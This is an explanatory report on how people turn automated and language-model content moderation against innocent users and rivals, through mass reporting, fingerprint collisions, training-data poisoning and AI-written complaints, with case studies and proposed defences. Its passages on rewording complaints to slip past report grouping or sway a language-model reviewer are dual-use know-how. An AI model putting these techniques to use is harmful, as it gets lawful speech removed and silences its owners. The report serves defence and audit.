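# How automated moderation is turned against legitimate speech and rivals, and how to prevent it

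## How automated moderation works and where it can be misused

Automated moderation is software that decides, or helps decide, whether content or an account breaks a service's rules. Social networks, marketplaces and video sites depend on it because people post far more than human reviewers could check. Users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

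Moderation software sometimes treats innocent material as a violation, which is called a false positive. Most false positives are accidents. An induced false positive is one that someone causes deliberately, for instance by sending false complaints about a competitor's shop until the shop is taken down. Guardrail models, which check the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system and can block them, can be misused in the same way.

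### Two aims of attack

People attack moderation systems with one of two aims. Spammers and traders in illegal goods want to get banned material past a filter, so they crop the image, speed up the audio or misspell the word. Other attackers want to get somebody else's lawful post or account taken down. When they succeed, the result is an induced false positive, which is the subject from here on.

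A matching system compares uploads with stored fingerprints of known material. Many fingerprints tolerate small changes, so a resized copy of a banned picture still matches. That tolerance sometimes lets someone build a harmless file with the same fingerprint as a banned one. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Common Automation Models* describes attackers using such collisions both to conceal violating material and to trick users into posting benign files that trigger penalties for serious violations.

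When a moderation team loosens its matching software to catch altered copies of banned posts, it can also help people get innocent posts removed on purpose. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading post about public health. The software should catch a screenshot of the post with a computer's menu bar across the top, but not a nearly identical copy in which two changed words make the headline true. If the matching is too strict, the software misses the screenshot. If it is too loose, Meta warns, it will remove millions of innocent posts.

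The two kinds of attack also affect a service's own statistics differently. Successful evasion leaves violating material where users can see it, and services measure how much of that material there is. The service counts a successful induced false positive as a violation found and removed unless the victim appeals and wins, so its enforcement figures can improve while the attack is working.

Four kinds of attacker come up repeatedly. State-linked groups target journalists, exiles and critics whom the state cannot easily silence by law. Political opponents want the other side's pages taken down, especially in the days before a vote. Commercial rivals gain sales when a competitor's listing or advertisement disappears, even for a weekend. Extortionists get an account suspended, or threaten to, then demand money to fix the problem or try to take over the account. TSPA mentions Instagram users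 who blamed their suspensions on mass false reports from scammers hoping to seize and resell their usernames.

### One post, from intake to training data

Suppose a small shop posts a photo of a kitchen knife with its price. The post is legal and follows the platform's rules, but a competitor wants it removed.

The post can enter moderation by several routes. A classifier, a model that scores how likely material is to break a rule, may examine it at upload. A matching system may compare it with a database of banned images. A user may report it under the service's own rules, or somebody may send a legal notice, a complaint that a law obliges the service to handle, such as a copyright claim. For most categories of violation, Meta's software detects more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

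Reports and notices are nonetheless the obvious way for a competitor to misuse moderation, because the complainant chooses the target and the accusation and can recruit others to repeat it. Mass reporting relies on this, using many coordinated or automated reports to try to get a target wrongly removed. Services have more reason to act on a legal notice, because ignoring it can cost them money. Germany's 2017 NetzDG law, for example, required services to delete "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours of a report, and TSPA notes that a service which automatically left such content up risked a significant fine. A cautious service under such a rule will tend to remove reported content.

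The competitor has less influence over the classifier and the matching system because he does not control the photograph. To manipulate them, he has to get something into the shop's account, get the shop to post a file he has prepared, or corrupt the list that the software matches against. Some of these lists are fingerprint databases that many platforms use, such as those kept by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so a wrong entry in one could affect far more than one service.

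Many services keep an allowlist of news outlets, public figures, government bodies and major brands, and software may not remove their posts without a higher standard of review. TSPA explains that services use such lists where a violation is very unlikely or a wrongful penalty would be very harmful. Services can fill the lists automatically, using signals such as follower counts. The knife shop is unlikely to qualify, so it is an easier target than a national retailer.

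A typical classifier then gives the post a score between 0 and 1, and the service sets thresholds that turn the score into a decision. In TSPA's illustration, the service automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a human reviewer. A photograph of a blade with a price might well score 0.85 on a model trained to find weapons sales. It would then wait in the queue, and the decision would depend on who reviewed it and how long they looked at it.

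Meta ranks posts for review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule, according to *How Meta prioritizes content for review* (2024). An outsider can therefore bring a review forward by sharing the post, but this does not decide the result. Reported posts and posts found by software go through the same routing and ranking, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes. A report does not guarantee human review, because where Meta's technology can analyse a reported post, it may act or decline to act with no person involved. Automation also lets Meta deal with identical reports together, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020), so a hundred copies of one complaint need not lead to a hundred separate reviews.

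At Meta, a model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a reviewer. The separation matters to anyone auditing a case because a wrongful removal may come from a bad prediction or from a bad rule about how to act on a reasonable one. Meta's software also acts on new posts that match or nearly match violating content it has on file, so one wrong decision about the knife photograph could remove every other shop's copy of the same manufacturer's picture. TSPA describes a far-reaching fault at Twitter, where a bug in March 2021 suspended users for up to 12 hours because they had typed the word "Memphis".

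A removal may bring a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties. Outsiders cannot enter strikes directly, but each false positive they induce can add one. A competitor who could never get a shop banned over one photograph may therefore succeed by targeting several.

The owner can then appeal, which is the innocent party's first chance to respond. Outsiders can interfere here too by flooding the appeals process, which delays genuine cases. TSPA notes that services usually automate less at this stage, since appeals are supposed to catch the automation's mistakes, though software now decides some appeals.

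Finally, Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its technology. If a reviewer wrongly confirms that the knife breaks the weapons rule, the classifier gets one more example of a kitchen knife labelled as a weapon, and similar photographs become slightly more likely to reach the queue. TSPA describes this loop, in which a biased model sends more of the same material for review and then learns from the results. It also warns against using raw user reports as labels, because people have harassed innocent users by falsely reporting them. One false label among millions has very little effect, but a sustained campaign could have more on a narrow topic or in a language with few other examples. An Arabic-language spam operation on Twitter has already interfered with training by posting large amounts of respectable-looking content containing spam components, which weakened the filter's ability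 to recognise the operation's advertisements.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because violations are rare, a classifier can be accurate by ordinary standards even when most of its flags are wrong.

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, so 1,000 posts are violations and 999,000 are innocent. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the innocent posts.

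| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,945 flags, 950 are right, which is 16%. The other 84% are false positives, and nobody has attacked anything yet.

In general, if p is the share of posts that break the rule, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

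p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

When violations are rare (p is tiny), the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. For even half of the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the service would have to cut f from 0.5% to just under 0.1%. It could instead raise the threshold for flagging, but it would then miss more real violations.

The assumed 0.1% is realistic. Meta estimated the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11% in late 2025, and of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%. (Meta measures prevalence by views rather than by posts, so the comparison is rough.)

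The accuracy of removals depends heavily on reviewers, who must overrule the classifier on about five in six of those 5,945 flags. At thirty seconds a flag, the job takes roughly fifty hours; at ten seconds, less than seventeen. The less time reviewers have, the more tempting it is to trust the flag. Suppose they correctly uphold all 950 true violations but also wrongly uphold 2% of the false positives. The service then removes about 100 innocent posts, and about one removal in ten is wrong. If haste raises that 2% to 10%, the service removes about 500 innocent posts, and a third of all removals are wrong, even though the classifier has not changed. An attacker who can fill the queue may therefore cause more wrongful removals without fooling any model, by leaving reviewers less time for each decision.

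The same arithmetic helps in reading published error rates. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but that is a percentage of all content, nearly all of which nobody ever questioned. In the worked example, reviewers who failed to catch a fifth of the false positives would wrongly remove 999 posts out of a million. That is also just under 0.1%, yet more than half of all removals would be mistakes. Meta's real ratio may be far better, but the published percentage is not enough to tell. A person judging whether a particular removal was fair needs to know what share of *removals* are wrong, preferably for that rule and that language.

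User reports should make flags more accurate, since people presumably report bad posts more often than good ones. If one in ten reported posts broke the rule, the same classifier's flags on reported posts would be right about 95% of the time instead of 16%. A service could reasonably act on such flags with little further checking. But the 95% figure holds only if people report honestly. If a competitor reports only posts that break no rules, every flag on those posts is false, yet the service trusts it as much as a flag on an honestly reported post.

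### Meta's move to language-model review in 2026

Until recently, the reviewer in that example was a person. Meta now often uses a large language model instead, the kind of software that powers chatbots.

Meta announced the change in March in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026). The company said it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages. On a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

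The rollout, announced in March 2026, went quickly. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace's Fortune article *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). Wallace took those figures from the Financial Times. A 25 June summary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the newspaper's account to four people familiar with the matter and dates the 50% figure to "this year". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the same change to 2025, before the rollout was announced, which is probably a mistake. The several outlets repeating the figure do not independently confirm it, because it comes from insiders through one newspaper.

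The 50% refers only to requests that would otherwise have gone to a human reviewer. Software was already making most of Meta's removals without any such request. The language models have taken over the second review, which has to filter out the false flags (84% in the worked example).

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives more of the newspaper's detail. Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. It had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The newspaper's informants said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies.

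To support its new moderation systems, Meta told the Guardian that on average they "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations, as quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both figures are relative, and Meta's statement gave no human error rate to apply them to. If human reviewers were wrongly removing 500 posts per million, 13% fewer mistakes would leave about 435, a worthwhile but modest improvement for innocent users.

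The average probably also hides large differences between categories. In March Meta reported an early test on adult sexual solicitation in which mistakes fell by more than 60%. If that result held up, at least one other category must have improved by less than 13%, or got worse, and the average does not show which. It is also unclear which model the 13% and 10% figures describe, because Meta was already citing them in June, around the time of the switch to Muse Spark, then attributed them to "the latest tests" in November. Meta's statements do not indicate that the tests included people deliberately trying to get innocent posts removed. A model could beat human reviewers on ordinary traffic and do worse against an attacker, because it tends to repeat the same mistake on similar inputs, while a pool of human reviewers will disagree with one another.

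Some of Meta's own staff doubt its use of language models for moderation. The Financial Times's sources said the company was moving too fast with too little oversight, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism. In November the Guardian's Aisha Down reported similar complaints. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage from her report in which employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said the systems handled nuance badly, especially outside English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of Down's report by the news site bdnews24.com, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services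 in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is steep, but part of it could reflect more people learning that the group exists, and the count does not separate wrongful removals by language models from those by older software. In July, for example, when the New York Times asked Meta about five wrongly banned accounts, a spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

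The autumn's elections produced more prominent failures. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, as Wallace recounts, it said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts, and Meta cited technical errors. These incidents show how hard it can be to learn why an automated system acted, even for a presidential campaign with a court involved. Brazil's electoral prosecutors complained that Meta had still not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. None of this is evidence that an outsider induced the restrictions.

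Outside scrutiny is at an early stage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how these systems work or how they test them. The same month, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research towards industry guidance in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta has made at least one specific commitment about human review, telling Brazil's electoral court that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

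## Mass reporting: who does it and whether it works

Platforms, journalists and academics have documented mass reporting in Vietnam, Pakistan, Indonesia, Russia, Bolivia, China and elsewhere. The evidence that people organise false reports is much stronger than the evidence that these reports get innocent posts removed. Organisers have to recruit helpers and share targets, which leaves chat groups, target lists and software that outsiders can find. But only the platform can see why it removed a particular post, and it rarely explains its decision.

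### Who organises the reports

In late 2021 Meta removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. The operators filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against a target, according to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* by Gleicher, then the company's head of security policy. They relied mainly on real accounts and duplicates of them. Many also ran fake copies of their targets' profiles and reported the real ones as fake, according to Meta's full report, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. Some openly offered takedowns, according to the Reuters text in FX Empire's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

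Gleicher's announcement does not give the number of targets who lost posts or accounts. One target, the activist Nguyen Van Dai, told Radio Free Asia that attackers had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time. He is probably right about the suspensions, but he could only infer that attackers caused them.

Gleicher does not name a sponsor either. According to Viet Tan's *Harmful network targets Vietnamese civil society*, which refers to internal Facebook documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company had "med/high confidence" that Vietnamese government and military bodies had commissioned and directed mass reporting and other harassment. Viet Tan is an activist group with an interest in the matter, since it has been a target itself. In 2023, after the network had been removed, its advocacy director said the group still relied on Facebook's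 human rights team to reverse automated decisions after mass reports, according to Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023).

Meta began developing a policy against mass reporting in early 2021 and announced several more removals over the next two years. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*, describe a Russian network that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for fictitious violations. CNN (2022) reported that the network had about 200 accounts and that its false accusations included hate speech. A much larger network in Indonesia, with about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages, mostly targeted people in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community. Its members replaced letters with numbers when posting about their targets to avoid detection, according to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial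 Threat Report* (2022).

Meta's *Q4 2022 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes a propaganda operation in Bolivia with 1,041 Facebook accounts and 450 Pages, and links it to the government and the ruling MAS party. The operators ran Pages that posed as independent news outlets, and used some of their fake accounts to falsely report the Pages of real news organisations and members of the opposition.

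Meta described all three campaigns as attempts and did not give their results. It did give a result for a network it linked to the Cuban government, in the same report as the Bolivian one. That network published attacks on the government's critics and called on people to report those critics, "with no success".

Little public evidence of new networks has appeared since then. On its *Security* page, Meta still lists mass-reporting networks among those it takes down, but the chapter on influence operations in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes none. The tactic may have declined, or software may now stop it. In 2022 Meta said it wanted to add automatic detection to its manual investigations of such networks, and a campaign that software stops may never appear in a threat report.

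Some organisers have no state or party behind them. *The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021) describes two groups that the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch monitored. One consisted of a few dozen teenagers who, judging by their Arabic, lived mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. They used freely available scripts that let one person report an Instagram user hundreds of times, usually for spam, impersonation or self-harm. A 16-year-old member said he took over the suspended accounts and sold them for $20 to $50.

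The other group, in Pakistan, had built a browser extension for mass-reporting Facebook users and sold licences for $10. It came with a list of targets that the group updated about twice a month. AlgorithmWatch counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including members of the Ahmadi religious minority, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, LGBTQ+ advocates, atheists, journalists and feminists. The group mostly accused them of running fake accounts or of religious hatred. The list shows whom the group wanted reported, but not whether anyone sent the reports. One man on the list, an atheist in Belfast, did not know whether the group had attacked him, because Facebook tells people nothing about reports against them.

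A Pakistan-based network that Facebook suspended in August 2020 also used a browser extension, called Auto Reporter, and chose similar targets. Its organisers posted links that took followers to Facebook's page for reporting a particular account, and they claimed more than 200 successes. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* (2020) could not confirm that reports had caused any of those removals. Some of the accounts had intentionally insulting fake names, which clearly broke Facebook's identity rules, and the network had an incentive to take credit even for removals that would have happened anyway.

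### Cases in which removals followed

Twitter made the clearest admission by a platform in December 2021, when it said it had wrongly suspended accounts after a large number of "coordinated and malicious reports". It had just introduced a rule that let people request the removal of photos or videos of themselves posted without their consent. Far-right activists used the rule against researchers and journalists who had photographed them at rallies, although Twitter had not meant it to cover newsworthy images. A Twitter spokesman said its "enforcement teams made several errors". Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy* quotes both statements from the Washington Post.

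Twitter could see its own records and had no obvious reason to invent a failure, so this is strong evidence that mass reporting can work, but weaker evidence that it often does. "Several errors" after a "significant amount" of malicious reports suggests that most of the reports failed. Reviewers also had little practice with the rule, which was only days old and depended heavily on judgement. They might have made fewer errors with an older, clearer rule.

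The highest published success rate comes from China. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Liu spent three months in the summer of 2022 inside a county-level cyberspace office in an eastern city and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The office had seven formal employees and no authority to order platforms to delete posts, though foreign observers often assume such offices have that power. Its staff had to report posts from their own phones, using the same "Report" button as everyone else.

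Ordinary reporting often failed because platforms gave less weight to accounts that reported too much, and did not know that these accounts belonged to officials. The office therefore organised a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them borrowed from other government offices, who would all report a post within a short time. In one week the group targeted 301 posts and got 286 removed, a success rate of 95%. Zhang and colleagues write that such rates were typical of what they saw.

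The office spent much of its time on trivial posts, because higher authorities and the platforms had already dealt with most politically sensitive material. Staff reported videos of teenagers smoking at school and newlyweds complaining about house prices, as well as posts making fun of the new mayor's clothes. Zhang and colleagues describe the deletion of such posts as false positives.

The 95% figure comes from the office's own weekly summary, and local offices like this one are under constant pressure to look effective to their superiors. Members did have to send in a screenshot of the platform's reply after each removal, which makes outright invention harder. The paper does not compare these posts with similar ones that received a single report. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the method's success partly to the office's connections with platforms, and a Chinese platform has political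 reasons to avoid trouble that an American one may not have. The figure therefore should not be applied to Facebook or TikTok.

AlgorithmWatch came closest to observing a removal from outside the platform. In November 2020 its reporters saw the username of a Dutch teenager, whom they call Emma, in a Telegram group they were monitoring, and contacted her. She had more than 20,000 Instagram followers. People had reported her five or six times in two years, and she had always got her account back. Two days after the conversation the account was gone, and two months later it was still unavailable. The timing strongly suggests that the group was responsible, but the reporters could not see Instagram's reason for the removal.

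In most of these cases, the evidence that a campaign took place is of a different kind from the evidence that it caused removals:

| Case | Evidence of a campaign | Evidence about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan-based network, 2020 | Facebook's investigation; outside researchers saw the posts | Organisers' claim of over 200 successes, unconfirmed |
| Instagram group, 2020 | Journalists watched its chat | Journalists saw one target's account disappear; cause inferred |
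| Vietnam, 2021 | Meta's investigation | One target's own account of five suspensions |
| Twitter, 2021 | Twitter's admission | Twitter's admission |
| Chinese county office, 2022 | Researchers worked alongside the staff | The office's own count |
| Cuba, reported in 2023 | Meta's investigation | Meta's statement that the calls to report failed |

### Does the number of reports matter?

Platforms generally maintain that a post comes down because it breaks a rule, however many people report it. TikTok has put this most firmly. It said in 2021 that mass reporting neither removes a post automatically nor makes moderators more likely to remove it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021). The second claim is much harder to guarantee than the first.

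The platforms have a good case on thresholds, because attackers would soon find and exploit any fixed number of reports that removed a post. Some people who write mass-reporting tools agree with TikTok, though they would gain from claiming otherwise. A self-described 14-year-old who had published a mass-reporting script told the Los Angeles Times that it could speed up the review of a video that broke the rules, but "won't work if there is not anything wrong with the video". Another toolmaker thought the worst outcome for an innocent user would be a brief block on posting, which TikTok would lift within minutes. Users of hacker forums often complain that the tools do not work.

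Ordinary moderation mistakes also explain some of the removals that targets blame on mass reporting. Popular creators get more views, more reports and probably more automated review, so reports and removals can rise together without one causing the other. Even a user who knows that hundreds of people reported a video cannot tell whether it would have stayed up without those reports.

Creators who believe that a large number of reports can get a video removed base their case mainly on removals that make no sense under the stated rule. Allen Polyakov, a gamer, told the Los Angeles Times that TikTok had removed videos of him playing Fortnite for nudity or sexual activity. People came into his live streams to boast that they had got his videos taken down. He won most of his appeals, but they took 48 to 72 hours, and by then the trend a video relied on might have passed. The boasts make mass reporting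 a more plausible explanation, though trolls can also claim credit for removals they didn't cause.

In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had experienced mass reporting and found that the attacks left them with few ways to get support and restricted their access to the platform's own help. The Web Foundation has run workshops for people in a similar position, who asked mainly for more transparency and due process. Such research is good evidence of how wrongful removals affect people and how hard it is to get help. It cannot show how often mass reporting succeeds, because people whom a campaign failed to harm may never notice it and so have no reason to volunteer for an interview.

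Some toolmakers agree with the creators. One told the Los Angeles Times that his program had removed videos that broke no rules until TikTok fixed the bug it relied on. A user of another tool said he could take down "almost anything" that was not "insanely popular". That exception is consistent with the extra review that many services give to prominent accounts. The newspaper could not test either man's claim. Francesco Bailo of the University of Technology Sydney, one of two academics it consulted, thought the tools might have worked when new but said nobody seemed to be maintaining them.

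The strong version of the platforms' claim, that the number of reports makes no difference, is probably false as a general rule. Twitter admitted that a flood of reports led to wrongful suspensions, and the Chinese office did far better with organised reports than with ordinary ones. There is no good public evidence that Facebook, Instagram or TikTok removes posts at a fixed number of reports. How much volume matters on those services is unknown and could vary by rule, language and year.

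A platform could fairly easily measure whether the number of reports affects removal. It could take posts that careful reviewers have already judged innocent, split them into matched groups, and run them through its normal process with either one simulated report per post or several hundred, then compare how many it would remove. An auditor should ask for the result of a test like this even if the platform says it has no threshold, because more reports could make removal more likely without any set number triggering it.

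### How volume could matter without a threshold

Even if the number of reports doesn't determine whether a service removes a post, a large campaign could still have an effect, most simply by moving the post up the review queue. A service that treats repeated reports as a sign that a post is urgent or probably harmful will review it sooner. This fits the young toolmaker's claim that his script only speeds things up. Faster review doesn't mean that a post breaks the rules, but without the campaign the post might never have been reviewed at all.

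Repeated reviews are more dangerous because each one gives a reviewer or a model another chance to make a mistake. A decision to leave the post up may settle only that report, so that the next one starts a new review. But a removal stands until the owner appeals successfully, so the attacker needs only one wrong decision, however many reports fail first. Meta's practice of handling identical reports together should reduce this risk if the software recognises them as the same complaint.

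Attackers can also accuse the same person of different things. The Indonesian network's reports alleged hate speech, impersonation, terrorism and bullying. A reviewer handling an impersonation complaint has to check whether the account holder is who she claims to be, while a hate speech complaint requires judging the words of a post. Passing one check does not protect an account from failing the other, and the checks may involve different models, thresholds and staff, some less reliable than others. An officer in the Chinese office told Zhang and colleagues that the stated reason made no difference once enough people reported together. He believed that the platforms he dealt with skipped the review and deleted the post to avoid trouble.

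A campaign aimed at many people can also overwhelm the staff who review reports, as Twitter described. Rushed reviewers may then make mistakes that affect users the attackers never targeted.

A large group of attackers is also more likely to find real violations. A person who has posted for ten years has probably broken some minor rule, perhaps one that did not exist at the time, and a hundred hostile readers might find the post when one probably would not. Removing it could be correct under the rules, and so would not count as a false positive, even though the service would never have looked at the post without the campaign. The accounts with fake names in the Stanford study are an example of how genuine violations can get mixed up with persecution.

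Finally, a classifier may use reports as one of its inputs. Because honest reports tend to point to bad posts, a model trained on past cases will learn to treat heavily reported posts as more suspect, even if no engineer sets a threshold. Extra reports would then raise a post's score, which might be enough to get a borderline post removed. TikTok says mass reporting does not make removal more likely, which would rule this out there if accurate. On Instagram, frequently reported accounts could also lose visibility, according to a marketing professional who told Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed it. This evidence is second-hand, but a target would find such an effect hard to detect because nothing gets removed.

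### Meta's decision to rely more on user reports

In January 2025 Meta changed its policy to rely more on reports before acting on less severe violations, because it wanted to make fewer mistakes. It would still search proactively for illegal content and other serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been wrong, excluding its measures against large-scale spam. This is a share of enforcement actions, whereas Meta's figure of less than 0.1% is a share of all content.

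Meta estimated that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of violating content stayed about the same for most rules, though bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The improvement cannot be credited to the reporting change alone, because Meta also switched off automated systems that were making too many errors, raised the confidence it required before a removal and sometimes added more layers of review.

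The change gives people who report posts more control over which minor violations Meta examines. For example, the knife shop and its competitor might post almost identical photos that may break a minor rule on how sellers can advertise blades. Under proactive enforcement, Meta's software would probably have flagged both photos or neither. If Meta waits for a report, the competitor can have the shop's photo examined while his own stays up. Meta might then apply the rule correctly to the one photo it reviews and still treat the two sellers unequally.

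For posts that break no rule, the effect is less clear. A false report may now start a case that would not otherwise exist, but the accusation then has to meet a stricter standard. Meta was also beginning to use language models to clear posts from the review queue when highly confident that they broke no rule. This should help against mass reporting, because the model can clear a plainly innocent post before a tired reviewer sees it. I would guess that a false report against an ordinary holiday photo became less likely to succeed, while a report against a borderline post became more useful to attackers. Meta's published results do not separate mistakes that began with a false report from other mistakes, so they cannot confirm this.

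### Complaints written by language models

A language model could easily write a thousand differently worded complaints about the same person, but there is little public evidence that anyone has done this on a large scale in reports made under a platform's own rules.

Every influence network described in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form. An influence-for-hire business based in Israel, which had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, connected automated accounts to an AI service that mass-produced relevant comments on the business's own posts. The same setup could produce complaints with little extra work. But Meta's chapter on these networks does not mention AI-written complaints, and the older mass-reporting campaigns were run without them.

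One reason may be that attackers gain little from good writing, since many reporting forms consist mostly of menus. Where a form has a text box, the wording could matter more. The officer in the Chinese office said that, in his team's experience, long complaints were more likely to succeed. A language model can write these with almost no effort. Varied wording could also get past software that groups identical reports. If a language model reviews the complaint along with the post, a confident and plausible accusation might influence its decision.

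A thousand well-written complaints would still look coordinated if they arrived together from connected accounts. Meta found the 2026 influence networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, and these signals remain when every message is different. To avoid being detected this way, attackers need accounts that look unconnected, which may be easier to get than they once were. In the same report, Meta describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes somebody was probably storing for later use as aged accounts. Meta does not connect them to mass reporting.

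## Weighing user reports so that volume does not decide

Instagram tells its users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes a post. A service can make that true by using reports only to choose what to review, and by making sure that a hundred reports buy no more reviews than one. The procedure, in order, is:

1. Merge all reports about the same post into one case.
2. Review each version of the post once, against every rule.
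3. Weight reporters by how often careful reviewers have agreed with them.
4. Test whether the reports are independent, and count a coordinated group as one reporter.
5. Limit how many reviews one person can start and how many one target can face.
6. Keep a fast queue for urgent cases, which the other steps must not delay.

### How honest are reports?

Ignoring reports would end mass reporting, but the service would lose a lot of honest information. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) examined 10 million abuse reports from Yahoo Answers, where people answered each other's questions. Yahoo set no limit on reports and did not punish false ones. Even so, the number of posts a person reported correlated closely with the number of those posts that Yahoo's inspectors then found in violation. The correlation was 0.80 for questions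 and 0.92 for answers, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that a reported post very probably broke the rules.

The correlations don't quite establish that, because the correlation would have been 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly half of everyone's reports. They do suggest that few people on Yahoo Answers reported a great deal and were nearly always wrong.

A smaller study found far more abuse. In November 2014 Twitter let the non-profit Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!) collect harassment reports from the public and pass on the serious ones. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) found that WAM!'s volunteers had judged 277 of 594 cases (47%) to be fake. Some of these reporters wanted to silence an account, while others pretended to be victims to waste the reviewers' time. But a bot sent nearly 250 of the fakes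 on a single day, and without them fewer than one case in ten was fake. The volunteers could not see Twitter's internal data, so they may have misjudged some cases in either direction.

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts 22.1 million in-app reports from Snapchat users in the second half of 2025 and 6.9 million enforcement actions in response, a rate of 31%. The rate was about 50% for both sexual content and drugs, 14% for harassment, and under 1% for impersonation, false information and terrorism. (These rates are enforcements divided by reports. Snap's own percentage column, despite its heading, shows each category's share of all enforcements.) Many of the reports that led to no enforcement were probably honest, since several people may report the same item and users often report things that are unpleasant but allowed.

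### One review for each version

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of insulting Arabic words, with a caption explaining that it wanted to reclaim them. Meta's rules allow this. Within three hours one user had reported the post for nudity and another for sexual solicitation. One moderator reviewed the nudity report and left the post up, but a second reviewed the solicitation report and removed the post as hate speech. A third restored it on appeal, a fourth removed it after a new report, and a fifth rejected the owner's second appeal.

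The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) counts three of those five decisions as errors, although all five moderators spoke fluent Arabic. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal. The owner said that trolls mass-reported the account, but three reports were enough to get this post removed. Meta had already found the post acceptable on appeal before the fourth review, and the new report gave it no reason to look again.

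The general risk is easy to calculate. If each review of an innocent post goes wrong with probability e, and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful removal in n reviews is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each review has a 1% error rate and a service reviews a post separately for each of a hundred reports, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, assuming the errors are independent. If the service merges the reports into one case and reviews it once, the chance is 1%.

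A deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input, changes this result. If it is wrong about 1% of innocent posts, the risk to a post stays at 1% even after a hundred reviews. But an owner whose post falls in that 1% will lose every time, including on appeal if the same model decides the appeal. The protection also disappears if the model reads the complaint along with the post, because rewording the complaint changes the input and gives the attacker another chance. Each update to the model does the same.

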